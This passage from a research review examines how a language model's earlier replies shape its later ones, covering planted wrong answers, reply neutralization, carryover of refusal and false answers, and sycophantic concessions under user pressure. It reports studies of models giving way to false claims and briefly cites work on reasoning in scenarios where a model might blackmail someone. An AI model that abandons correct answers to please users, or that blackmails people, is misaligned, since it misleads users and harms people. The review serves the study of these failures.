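If $b$ is 0.1, raising $r$ from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the chance of recovery from 50% to 80%. So how long a run lasts depends largely on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors. In 2,518 agent runs that the study cites, agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. According to the study, such records can't separate the effect of an error from the difficulty of the task, and experiments with injected histories are among the few methods that can.

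### Repeating one wrong answer

In the running sum, each turn asks for something new. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested what happens when the user repeats the same question. They planted a wrong answer in the assistant's history, and the user then asked again without saying that anything was wrong. After one or more such turns, the model wrote its own answer. For maths and code, the planted answer was usually the model's own most common mistake. For multiple-choice questions, it was a wrong option picked at random.

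One test used 43 problems about the positions and intersections of shapes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no planted answer and after two planted wrong ones:

| Model | No planted answer | Two planted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 |

Nam and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of 37% relative to each model's starting score. The drop varied widely between models, with GPT-4.1 losing 29 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 5. On programming problems, five planted wrong solutions lowered scores by an average of 36%, also in relative terms. They tested each model on 50 programming problems it had failed on its first try, so the result may not apply to problems a model usually solves.

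Each model attempted the same problems with and without the planted answers, so differences in difficulty can't explain the lower scores. The format of the planted answers might explain part of the drop. In the shape problems they were bare answers with no working, and Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 models stop writing out their working when earlier replies contain none, even if the instructions ask for it. Skipping the working could lower scores by itself. But scores fell by a similar 39% when the wrong answer came from the user and the model had no bare reply to imitate. Planting bare, correct answers to other questions would be a useful control.

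Repeating the mistake makes things worse. Nam and colleagues gave three small models up to five copies of a wrong answer on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows average scores:

| Model | No mistakes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 52.3 | 49.3 |

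The first copy causes the largest share of the total loss, between 40% and 67%. The effect also depends heavily on the questions. After five copies, Qwen3-4B's score had fallen by only two points on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, but from 40.9 to 15.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Many of the wrong answers are copies of the planted one. Nam and colleagues tested seven small models on GPQA Diamond and found that, on average, 65% of their wrong answers matched the planted one after two planted copies and 89% after ten. Each question has three wrong options and the planted one was random, so about a third of the wrong answers would have matched if the models had ignored the history.

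Models converge on correct planted answers too. After ten copies of a planted answer, Gemma-2-9B gave almost the same answer in all 50 attempts at a question, whether the planted answer was right or wrong. This suggests that it was repeating its supposed earlier answer and hadn't simply become worse at the questions. The self-conditioning in the running sum can't be this kind of copying, because each new word requires a new total.

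Nam and colleagues tested this copying with a programming problem that asks whether a single swap can put three cards, marked a, b and c, in order. They planted a working but clumsy program that lists the answer for each of the six arrangements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used this approach in none of 50 attempts without the planted program, but in all 50 after five planted copies. GPT-4.1 used it once and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

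Nam and colleagues think models copy wrong answers even when they are sure, because how well a model solved a problem unaided was only weakly related to how well it did after seeing wrong answers. That holds for GPT-4.1 and most of the small models, but not for the two strongest models on the shape problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (correlation 0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73), which resisted planted errors better on problems they could already solve.

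### Emptying the model's replies

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach. They replayed the user's messages from completed sharded conversations, replaced every earlier model reply with a neutral "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final reply.

Emptying the models' earlier replies raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from .550 to .577, a gain of .027 with a 95% confidence interval of .013 to .041. The same five models had scored .186 lower on average when the task arrived in pieces instead of all at once, so emptying the replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

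A shorter context doesn't seem to explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, scores rose by .069 with the short placeholder and by .068 when Li and colleagues repeated it to match the length of each original reply. The difference is uncertain by about .04 either way, so a small effect of length is still possible. Repeated acknowledgements are also unusual in a conversation and may have effects of their own.

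The small average gain conceals large changes in both directions. Li and colleagues give the outcomes for 1,924 conversations on tasks that the model either passes or fails:

| Original result | Passed with emptied replies | Failed with emptied replies |
|---|---|---|
| 595 failures | 303 | 292 |
| 1,329 successes | 1,134 | 195 |

Emptying the replies turned 303 of the 1,924 conversations from failures into successes and 195 from successes into failures. The net gain of 108 raised the success rate by 5.6 percentage points, from 69.1% to 74.7%. A perfect selector would empty the replies only in the 303 conversations where this helps, raising the success rate by 15.7 points to 84.8%.

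That ceiling applies to a choice between keeping all the replies and emptying all of them. Editing individual replies might rescue some of the other 292 failures. But some of the 303 rescues may be luck that no selector could predict, because these models can give different results on the same input even at temperature 0.

The average gain comes from a single task, Actions, where scores rose by .223. Since Li and colleagues weight the six tasks equally, scores on the other five must have fallen by about .012 on average.

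The gain on Actions may have little to do with errors, because earlier replies can cause a failure without containing a mistake. In the task about three gardens, a model that makes one call per turn fails here too, because Li and colleagues grade only the last reply. When the earlier calls are removed from the transcript, the model has more reason to make all three at once and pass.

Emptying the model's earlier replies lowered scores on Code by .133. Those replies often contain a draft program that already meets some of the user's requirements, and without it the model has to start again. DeepSeek V3.2's scores fell by .149 on average across the tasks, while those of the other four models rose by about .07.

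### Editing one reply at a time

Because emptying all the replies removes useful ones along with harmful ones, Li and colleagues also tested replies one at a time. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when it received the whole task in one message. In each replay, they replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write all the later replies again.

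At least one of these edits improved the final score in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), and more than one did in 100 of those. But with each conversation weighted equally, 57.6% of edits left the score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. Edits to earlier replies helped slightly more often, but a reply's position was a poor predictor of whether editing it would help.

These figures probably overstate how often a single reply caused the failure. On the pass-or-fail tasks, all the chosen conversations had failed, so an edit could only help or do nothing. The researchers also tried about six edits per conversation. If any edit, regardless of its content, gave a failed conversation a one-in-ten chance of passing, six independent tries would produce at least one pass 47% of the time. That is close to the 48.4% of pass-or-fail conversations that an edit turned into a success.

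Li and colleagues checked whether the results were repeatable by taking the edit with the largest effect from each of 60 conversations and running it twice more. In 43 of the 60, all three runs showed the same result, whether the edit helped, harmed or did nothing, so pure chance is an unlikely explanation for most of these effects. This doesn't establish that the content of the removed reply was the problem, because a harmless rewording might have changed the outcome just as reliably. Comparing each edit with such a rewording would test this.

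The researchers also looked inside Qwen3-14B for signs of which replies mattered. They recorded its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) as it read the user's later messages. Within the same conversation, helpful edits changed these activations slightly more than edits that had no effect. When they pooled all the edits, the difference reversed because the two groups contained different mixes of tasks.

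Further tests were inconclusive. Li and colleagues restored the original activations to see whether the benefit of an edit would disappear. On Data-to-text, the results from two sets of conversations agreed only loosely, and in the second set the effect wasn't distinguishable from zero. Attention weights, which measured how strongly the model drew on a reply, didn't predict whether editing that reply would help. Other measures gave a clear result on Actions or on Code but not on both, so these tests can't yet identify harmful replies in advance.

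### Planted errors and real ones

Planting errors that the model didn't make in that conversation can bias the results in either direction. *Pigeonholing* plants wrong answers to questions that the model would often have answered correctly, then measures how many correct answers the model loses. A model's own mistakes are mostly on questions that are hard for it, where it has fewer correct answers to lose.

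Nam and colleagues also let models retry questions after their own answers, with no feedback. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-4B scored 43.4% with one attempt, 51.0% with two and 54.0% with three. No model's score fell with further attempts, which suggests that a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. If so, within two retries Qwen3-4B correctly answered about a fifth of the questions it had first got wrong, even with its earlier wrong answers in the conversation.

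Planted text can also have too little effect because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied this in models' written reasoning, using scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand or took from other models barely changed what the model went on to do, and models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacement sentences that the model itself had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. Earlier chat replies may work differently from reasoning in progress, but the result suggests that a weak response to a planted error doesn't prove a real one would be harmless.

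Neutralization avoids this problem because it removes replies the model really wrote. Its weakness, as with any replay, is that the user can't react. A real user who received "Acknowledged" five times in a row would complain or leave. Nam and colleagues' user doesn't react either, and repeats the question without ever saying what was wrong with the last answer.

An agent's error may also exist outside the transcript. In the running sum, the total exists only in the conversation, so changing the history changes the total too. A coding agent that makes a mistake may also have written it into a file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments on self-conditioning had no environment outside the conversation, so they couldn't separate the effect of an error from the effect of its record. As its title indicates, removing the record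 while the faulty file remains can leave the agent worse off.

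## How long a behaviour persists and what in the model carries it

Changing a model's earlier replies can change its later ones, but most of the experiments above measured only the next reply or the final one, so they don't show how quickly the influence of a single reply fades. If it fades within a few turns, an early mistake matters only briefly, and lock-in needs further explanation.

### A chain with two states

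Simhi and colleagues describe a conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. At each turn a behaviour, such as refusing a request, is either present (+) or absent (−). The transition matrix holds the four possible probabilities, with a row for each state of the current turn and a column for each state of the next:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} P(+\mid +) & P(-\mid +) \\ P(+\mid -) & P(-\mid -) \end{pmatrix}$$

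Each row adds up to 1, so $P(-\mid -) = 1 - P(+\mid -)$. Simhi and colleagues' measure of carryover is the trace, the sum of the diagonal, which can therefore be written:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(T) = P(+\mid +) + P(-\mid -) = 1 + \lambda_2, \qquad \lambda_2 = P(+\mid +) - P(+\mid -)$$

$\lambda_2$ is the matrix's second eigenvalue (the first is always 1). It equals the probability of the behaviour after a turn that showed it minus the probability after a turn that didn't. With no carryover, the two rows are identical, so $\lambda_2$ is 0 and the trace is 1.

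$\lambda_2$ also determines how fast the effect of an earlier turn fades. Suppose the behaviour has probability $x$ at some turn in one conversation and $y$ in another. One turn later, the probabilities are $P(+\mid -) + \lambda_2 x$ and $P(+\mid -) + \lambda_2 y$. Each turn therefore multiplies the gap between them by $\lambda_2$, and after $k$ turns a fraction $\lambda_2^k$ of the gap is left.

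For each of three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) and six sets of questions, Simhi and colleagues ran 100 conversations of 20 turns. Two sets contain factual questions and two contain requests that a model might refuse. The other two test sycophancy. In one the user gives a right answer but claims to be usually wrong, and in the other the user claims expertise and gives a wrong answer. The table shows the traces with similar questions next to each other, with the questions shuffled, and in a further check on Llama alone:

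| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions together | Shuffled | Same question, different previous turn (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
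| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Taken at face value, the first column shows strong carryover for refusal and weak carryover for false answers. Even for refusal, where $\lambda_2$ is about .58, the carryover fades within a few turns, and less than 7% of an initial difference in the chain remains after five. For false answers, less than 2% remains after two turns.

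Runs of the same behaviour can still be long. On SORRY-Bench, after refusing one request, models refused the next 90% of the time, which implies an average run of ten refusals. But they refused about three quarters of these requests overall, so runs would average about four even if earlier turns had no effect.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar traces, from 1.02 to 1.14 for false answers and from 0.99 to 1.40 for sycophancy. Simhi and colleagues left out refusal for these two models because their providers filter requests before they reach the model.

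### A worked example from medical questions

*ThReadMed-QA* reports results on more natural conversations. Its 238 test conversations come from a Reddit forum where patients question verified physicians. The tested model answers each of the patient's questions while its own earlier answers remain in the context. GPT-4o compares every answer with the physician's and grades it as wrong, partly correct or correct.

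GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a correct one, so $\lambda_2$ is about .386 − .063 = .32. Treating this as a two-state chain gives the following chances of a wrong answer:

| Turns later | After a wrong answer | After a correct answer | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.6% | 6.3% | 32 points |
| 2 | 18.8% | 8.3% | 10 points |
| 3 | 12.4% | 9.0% | 3 points |

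Both columns settle at about 9%. The 38.6% has a 95% confidence interval of 27.1% to 50.0%, so the excess after three turns could be from 1 to 8 points. The calculation also ignores partly correct answers, which made up nearly half of GPT-5's answers. GPT-5 was wrong on 11.3% of all turns, which suggests its error rate after any answer that wasn't wrong was nearer 8%. That would make $\lambda_2$ slightly smaller.

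*ThReadMed-QA* reports the ratio of the two rates instead of the difference. A wrong answer multiplies the risk of another by 6.1 for GPT-5, 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.9 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5's ratio is so much higher mainly because it rarely goes wrong after a correct answer. The differences are 32, 31 and 19 points respectively, so GPT-5's errors persist about as much as Gemini's.

### Lasting influence or similar questions?

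None of these figures shows that one answer affected the next, because neighbouring questions tend to be alike. The problem is most obvious for refusal. Given five requests in a row for help with weapons, a model that judges each one on its own will refuse all five.

Simhi and colleagues therefore ran the check in the last column of the table. They cut each set to 200 questions so that the same question came up in several conversations, and kept only the questions that had followed both a turn with the behaviour and a turn without it. Each trace in that column is the sum of the two probabilities they report.

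The researchers consider these results consistent with their main ones, and all six sums are above 1, but most are much lower than in the first column. On Do-Not-Answer, $\lambda_2$ drops from .59 to .05, and for false answers it is only .03, with no margin of error given. The columns aren't strictly comparable, since the last covers one model and a smaller selection of questions. Still, similar neighbours seem to account for most of the apparent carryover of refusals and false answers, and for less of the carryover of sycophancy. The researchers also didn't choose the previous state in this check, so other differences between the conversations may remain.

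*ThReadMed-QA* replaced all of the model's earlier answers with the physicians' and had it answer the later questions again. If earlier wrong answers were lowering later scores, the scores should have risen. On the third question, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 47.3 to 50.8, but GPT-5 fell from 59.0 to 50.0, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also got worse, and Gemini's change was within the noise. The paper concludes that scores decline over a conversation mainly because follow-up questions are harder.

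That is probably right about the decline, but the swap is a crude test of carryover. GPT-5 was wrong on about one turn in nine. Even if every wrong answer added 32 percentage points to the risk of error on the next turn, removing them would lower the overall error rate by less than 4 percentage points. The swap could easily have raised it by more than that in other ways. Physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's 386, so a model that picked up their brevity may have left out points that the grader was looking for. Replacing only the wrong answers, and grading only the turn after each, would be a much more precise test.

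### How influence could build up

A two-state chain assumes that only the last turn matters, so ten wrong answers in a row have no more effect than one. It can therefore produce lock-in only if $\lambda_2$ is very close to 1. Real models don't quite fit that assumption. Simhi and colleagues found that turns two or three back still had some effect, though much less than the last turn. Nam and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling as they planted more copies of a wrong answer.

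Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured this build-up with up to 128 planted exchanges. Each exchange asked whether the assistant would say a certain statement, and the planted reply was always the one that fitted a chosen persona, for example a psychopathic one. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same persona. With $p$ for that probability and $N$ for the number of planted exchanges, their formula is:

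$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ reflects how likely the behaviour was at the start, $\gamma$ is the strength of each example, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. Plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, $p$ follows an S-curve. It passes one half at:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With invented values of $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of the behaviour is 2% with no examples, 12% after 4, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. The first few examples raise the probability only a little, and then it rises fairly quickly.

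In a real conversation, the model would supply the examples itself, adding one each time it showed the behaviour, just as every red draw from Heckman's urn adds red balls. A few chance occurrences early on could then make the behaviour permanent. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test this, because they wrote all the exchanges themselves and never mixed in replies that went against the persona. Most of their results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

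In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) started a model from the same square of a maze with one of two planted histories. In one, the last four moves had led efficiently towards that square (left, left, up, up). In the other, the model appeared to have gone back and forth (right, left, right, left). The model then had 60 moves to reach the goal, and the researchers ran this 64 times.

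The bad history continued to hurt performance when the model could see only the last six moves, even though the planted moves soon dropped out of view. The model scored only 3.1, whereas a version with the same bad start that periodically deleted all but the latest move scored 32.8. The most likely explanation is that the model copied the back-and-forth pattern while the planted moves were visible, then kept copying its own repetitions. A behaviour can therefore outlast the text that started it. The planted moves were the same length in both histories and ended on the same square, so neither length nor difficulty explains the difference.

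### Continuing the pattern

Sinha and colleagues explained self-conditioning by models' tendency to continue text in the most likely way, but the idea is older.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied how an early error affects the rest of a single reply. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were asked yes/no questions that are hard to answer without working them out first, such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 isn't prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 isn't a factor of 9677.

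Across three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing. They conclude that the models made these claims to be consistent with the first word of their answers, since they could identify the claims as false. The evidence is suggestive, but the right answer to the separate questions was usually "no", so a model biased towards "no" would also have done well. Asking about true claims too could have ruled this out.

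Exposure bias is an older name for a related problem. During ordinary training, a model predicts each token from text someone else wrote, but in use it continues its own output. After a mistake, it is continuing a kind of text it rarely saw in training, so it may make more mistakes.

Nam and colleagues found that small models mostly repeated the particular wrong answer in their history, and also converged on correct answers planted there. This looks more like continuing a pattern than reacting to unfamiliar text, since unfamiliar text should make a model less accurate after any strange history, without necessarily making its new errors resemble the old ones. Exposure bias should also be a smaller problem than it once was, because developers now train chat models on replies that the models generated themselves.

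The same tendency can also be described as in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the context without any change to its weights. Developers rely on this when they put a few sample questions and answers before the real question. A model's earlier replies have the same form as these samples, whether or not they are good. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that final answers closely resembled the reply before them, about equally whether that reply was helpful or misleading.

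The planted personas and the maze are interventions, so they are good evidence that models treat earlier replies as examples. They don't show whether a model would still copy a reply that the context had marked as a failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this with six very small models (up to 1.7 billion parameters) that had to call software tools. Each history contained a faulty call, such as one missing a required argument, followed by an error message. Among four candidate calls, the chance of the model choosing the faulty one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it.

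Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. Most of the increase remained. On average, 83% of it came from the call being in the context, and the error message had little effect in either direction. When the task was to repair a program, error messages did make the models less likely to repeat the faulty code, but far too weakly to offset their tendency to copy it.

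This may apply less to larger models, because within each model family the bigger model copied less. When Gumaan checked for exact repetition, the three SmolLM2 models reproduced the failed call in 27% to 43% of cases, while the other three models did so in 3% or fewer.

### Attention to earlier replies

Copying has to happen through attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it computes the next one. Wan and colleagues looked for signs of copying in agents playing text games and doing simulated household and shopping tasks. They found that tokens in a reply attended unusually strongly to tokens at around the same position in earlier replies, which appears as diagonal lines in a plot of attention. As the conversation went on, the share of attention going to earlier replies grew, while the share going to the user's messages stayed about the same.

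They call the tendency to imitate earlier replies conversational inertia, and suggest that diagonal attention causes it. Their evidence for this is correlational, and they say they haven't established cause and effect. Agents often use the same template for every reply, so the same words appear in matching positions, and diagonal attention might only reflect that shared format. They also trained a model in a way that reduced diagonal attention and raised scores, but the training could have raised scores for another reason.

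*Lost with a Map* did intervene on attention, though it tested details the user had stated, such as those for a hotel or train booking. When the researchers stopped eight models from attending to the words where a detail first appeared, the models picked the correct value 20% to 24% of the time, down from 47% to 61%. Blocking other stretches of text of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

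Hiding the mention of a value lowered the value's log-odds against the alternative by an average of 14.7 while the value was current and 6.3 after the user had replaced it. So attention carries early text forward, including text that no longer applies. None of these studies blocked attention to a model's own mistaken reply to see whether the mistake stops recurring, a test needed to support Wan and colleagues' explanation.

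### Regions of hidden states

Simhi and colleagues propose that a model can get stuck in one region of its hidden states, which are its activations at a particular layer. They recorded the hidden state at the first token of every answer, averaged these separately for turns with and without a given behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for false answers.

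The trace tends to be higher when the angle is larger, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the 18 combinations of model and question set. Simhi and colleagues describe this as a geometric trap, in which a wide separation makes it hard for the model to move from one behaviour to the other. They say the correlation doesn't strictly demonstrate causation.

Their other results are evidence against the trap. When they shuffled the questions, the traces fell almost to 1, but the angles hardly changed. For instance, Llama's angle on SORRY-Bench was 67 degrees before shuffling and 69 after. A wide angle is therefore not enough to keep a model in its current behaviour. They also measured how far the hidden state turned when the model switched behaviour, expecting it to stop short of the full angle. It covered 94% of the angle on SORRY-Bench, where carryover is among the strongest, and about 50%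 to 70% for false answers, where carryover is weakest.

A simpler reading is that the angle measures how different two kinds of reply are. A refusal and a helpful answer differ from the first word, whereas a true and a false answer to a trivia question look similar. Refusals also cluster when similar requests do. Together, these two facts would link large angles to high traces even if nothing trapped the model.

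Directly changing the hidden states does affect behaviour. Besides planting exchanges, Bigelow and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state to push it towards a persona. Steering shifted the S-curve, so the model needed fewer planted exchanges to adopt the persona, or more if they steered the other way. They added a term for steering to their formula, which then predicted behaviour at steering strengths not used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98.

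This shows that hidden states can control such a behaviour, but not that earlier replies influence later ones by shifting the hidden states in the same direction. To test that, researchers could insert a refusal into a conversation, cancel the shift it causes in the hidden states, and check whether the model still refuses more often afterwards. Li and colleagues tried something similar by restoring the original activations after editing a reply, but their results were inconclusive.

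## Giving way to the user and what follows

Sycophancy kept the most carryover on average in Simhi and colleagues' same-question check, but their simulated user pressured the model in every turn. A second concession may therefore be a result of the first or of the new objection.

### Most concessions come at the first objection

UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 conference in November 2026. The researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing and later by claiming expertise and citing fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and about eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026).

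*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found much the same with eight models and three pushes towards a particular answer. In 2,453 cases the model had adopted that answer by the end. It first did so after the first push in 84% of these cases, after the second in 9% and after the third in 7%. Emotional appeals and fallacious arguments worked slightly less well than simply repeating the answer.

Later objections had fewer chances to succeed because some models had already conceded. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) corrects for this by counting only conversations without an earlier concession. Models were still most likely to concede at the first objection in 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and question set. Two of the most capable models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, conceded less often when the user's statement was stronger.

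A model that has resisted one objection may be less likely to give way to the next even if resisting did not make it firmer, as Heckman's urns illustrate. Suppose a model gives way 80% of the time on half of all questions and 5% of the time on the other half, regardless of its earlier replies. It then gives way to 42.5% of first objections. The questions on which it resists are mostly from the 5% half, so a second objection succeeds only 18% of the time and, if the model resists again, a third succeeds only 8% of the time.

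The same unevenness can make one concession seem to cause the next. If the user in this example asks a question again and objects again, the model gives way 76% of the time if it gave way before and 18% of the time if it resisted. This 58-point gap appears even though the first reply had no effect on the second.

Spreading the pressure over several turns can still make a difference. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 4B the same cues in favour of a false answer either one at a time or all together near the end. The model adopted the false answer 27.3 percentage points more often when the cues came one at a time. It replied equally often in both versions, but when the cues were spread out, more of its replies came after the pressure had begun. These extra chances to give way may explain the difference, even if the cues had no cumulative effect.

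### A test without continuing pressure

The Berlin Wall conversation could decisively test whether a concession causes later errors. A researcher would write two versions with the same user messages, including neutral later questions, and plant a reply in each. The model would accept 1991 in one version and hold to 1989 in the other. Planting both replies keeps the model's own readiness to concede from determining which conversations contain a concession. If the model made more errors after the planted concession, the concession would be the cause.

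The test could include two more versions in which the user makes a neutral remark instead of objecting. The model changes its answer in one and keeps it in the other. These versions would show whether a changed answer influences later turns more when the user demanded the change.

The best-known benchmarks for sycophancy weren't designed to answer this question. SycEval (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) challenges a model's answers to maths and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which reran the test, reports that when the model's first answer is right, another model invents a wrong answer and fabricates support for it. When the first answer is wrong, the rebuttal argues for the right one, again with fabricated support. *PARROT* (2025) gives SycEval's overall rate of sycophancy as nearly 58%, with most changes going from wrong to right.

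SycEval also reports that sycophancy persisted in 78.5% of cases. However, the rebuttals continued after the first concession, so the figure combines any lasting effect of that concession with the effect of new pressure. Interpreting it also requires a baseline, since in the invented example above 76% of concessions would recur even if earlier concessions had no influence on later ones. The rerun gives each rebuttal its own short conversation, which prevents pressure from accumulating but leaves no later turn in which a concession could persist.

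SYCON Bench (Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses five-turn conversations and records when the model first abandons its position and how often it changes position. The number of changes can distinguish a model that flips once from one that wavers, but the user argues throughout. *SPINE* (2026) applies pressure for up to 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply. This is more like a real argument, but it makes the effect of a concession harder to isolate because a model that concedes receives different messages from one that doesn't.

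Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, propose a score that takes recovery into account. They start with questions the model answers correctly and challenge it repeatedly, either with the same message each time or with eight different ones in random order. If $s_i$ is 1 when the model gives the correct answer in round $i$ and 0 otherwise, with round 0 being the original answer, the position-weighted consistency is:

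$$f^{\gamma}(\mathbf{s}) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} s_i\,\gamma^i, \qquad 0 < \gamma < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Because $\gamma$ is below one half, each round counts for more than all later rounds combined. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and four challenges, a model that gives way at the first but is correct after the other three scores 1.25, while a model that resists the first but is wrong after the other three scores 1.40. Recovery raises a model's score, but it affects the ranking only among models that did equally well up to that point. The average number of correct rounds after the first concession would be more useful for studying lock-in.

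*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) sends four scripted messages to 60 models and counts a position as lost if the model gives it up on any turn. This makes sense for measuring resistance, but a model that recovers immediately gets the same result as one that never does.

### After the user stops pushing

Dutta and colleagues come closest to the decisive test. They used factual questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings, then had the user argue for a particular wrong answer over as many as four turns. As soon as the model adopted it, they saved the conversation and continued it in several separate ways. The table shows how often five of the models gave way, and how often they then answered correctly with the history kept or in a fresh conversation:

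| Model | Gave way (%) | Correct with history kept (%) | Correct in a fresh conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8 | 8.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7 | 54.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5 | 100.0 | 87.1 |

Llama and R1-Distill-Qwen gave way to the user about equally often. Llama almost never returned to the right answer later in the conversation, but R1-Distill-Qwen did in all 62 cases. How easily a model concedes is therefore a poor predictor of how long the concession lasts.

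The last two columns aren't strictly comparable, because only the fresh version included an instruction to answer independently. In a follow-up with identical wording, Llama was correct in 16 of 46 cases with its full history, and in 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models tested weren't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

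Another of their edits suggests that Llama's errors had causes besides the concession. They deleted everything from the first objection onwards, including the concession, but kept the original question and the model's correct answer. Llama then answered only 23 of 46 questions correctly, compared with 42 when the history was empty. The final question included an instruction to disregard any earlier claims, and Llama may have applied it to its own correct answer. A user who repeats a question may also seem to be hinting that the first answer was wrong.

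A model that fails to recover from a concession may hedge or decline to answer instead of supporting the false claim. Across five models and 126 concessions, 68 of the answers given with the full conversation history were correct, 36 hedged or declined to answer, and only 20 clearly endorsed the false claim.

Some evidence also suggests that concessions fade. After milder disagreement, Llama answered 24 of 47 questions correctly when asked again at once and 33 after five neutral exchanges, compared with 39 in a fresh conversation. This recovery closed more than half the gap, but it was slower than Simhi and colleagues' figures for sycophancy would imply. They asked a new question each turn, whereas here the model had to take back a particular answer.

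Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger models through online services and recorded 87 concessions. These models gave the right answer in 79 cases with the history kept and 75 in a fresh conversation, so the history did no overall harm. The decisive test would replace the model's concession with a firm reply and leave the user's messages unchanged. None of the reported comparisons does this, so the user's false claims could account for any effect of the history.

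Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, examined what happens when the user openly withdraws the pressure. The user insists on a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and then admits to having been wrong. For a wrong option $w$, the measure is the probability the model still gives it compared with a conversation that had no pressure:

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(w) - p_{\text{clean}}(w)$$

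Shnaidman tested seven models on two sets of questions, giving 14 combinations. Retractions and instructions to ignore the earlier claims fully reversed the claims' effect in at most three of them. On MMLU-Pro, Mistral-7B still gave the wrong option 66 percentage points more probability after such an instruction than in a clean conversation. For Qwen2.5-14B, the increase was 27 points on the same questions but small on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

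To count as fully recovered, a model had to return almost to its original levels on accuracy and several measures of probability, so it could choose the right option and still fall short. Control experiments ruled out conversation length and the mere mention of the wrong answer as explanations. But after a retraction, the user's earlier claims and the model's replies both stay in the context, so the remaining effect may come from either. The models were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

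*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models tend to agree more when their context includes earlier interactions with the user, though this varied by model. When a study compares a long history with an empty one, some of the difference might therefore appear even if the model had never conceded anything.

Models can also take back an agreement without being asked. When a cheerful user pushed a personal choice in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed it in 85% of cases at the second turn. Endorsement fell to 30% when the user's mood then changed to despair, compared with 72% at the same turn when the user had been in despair all along. The earlier endorsement didn't stop the model from changing its position, although a sudden change of mood may be a good reason to reconsider.

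### Two opposing pulls

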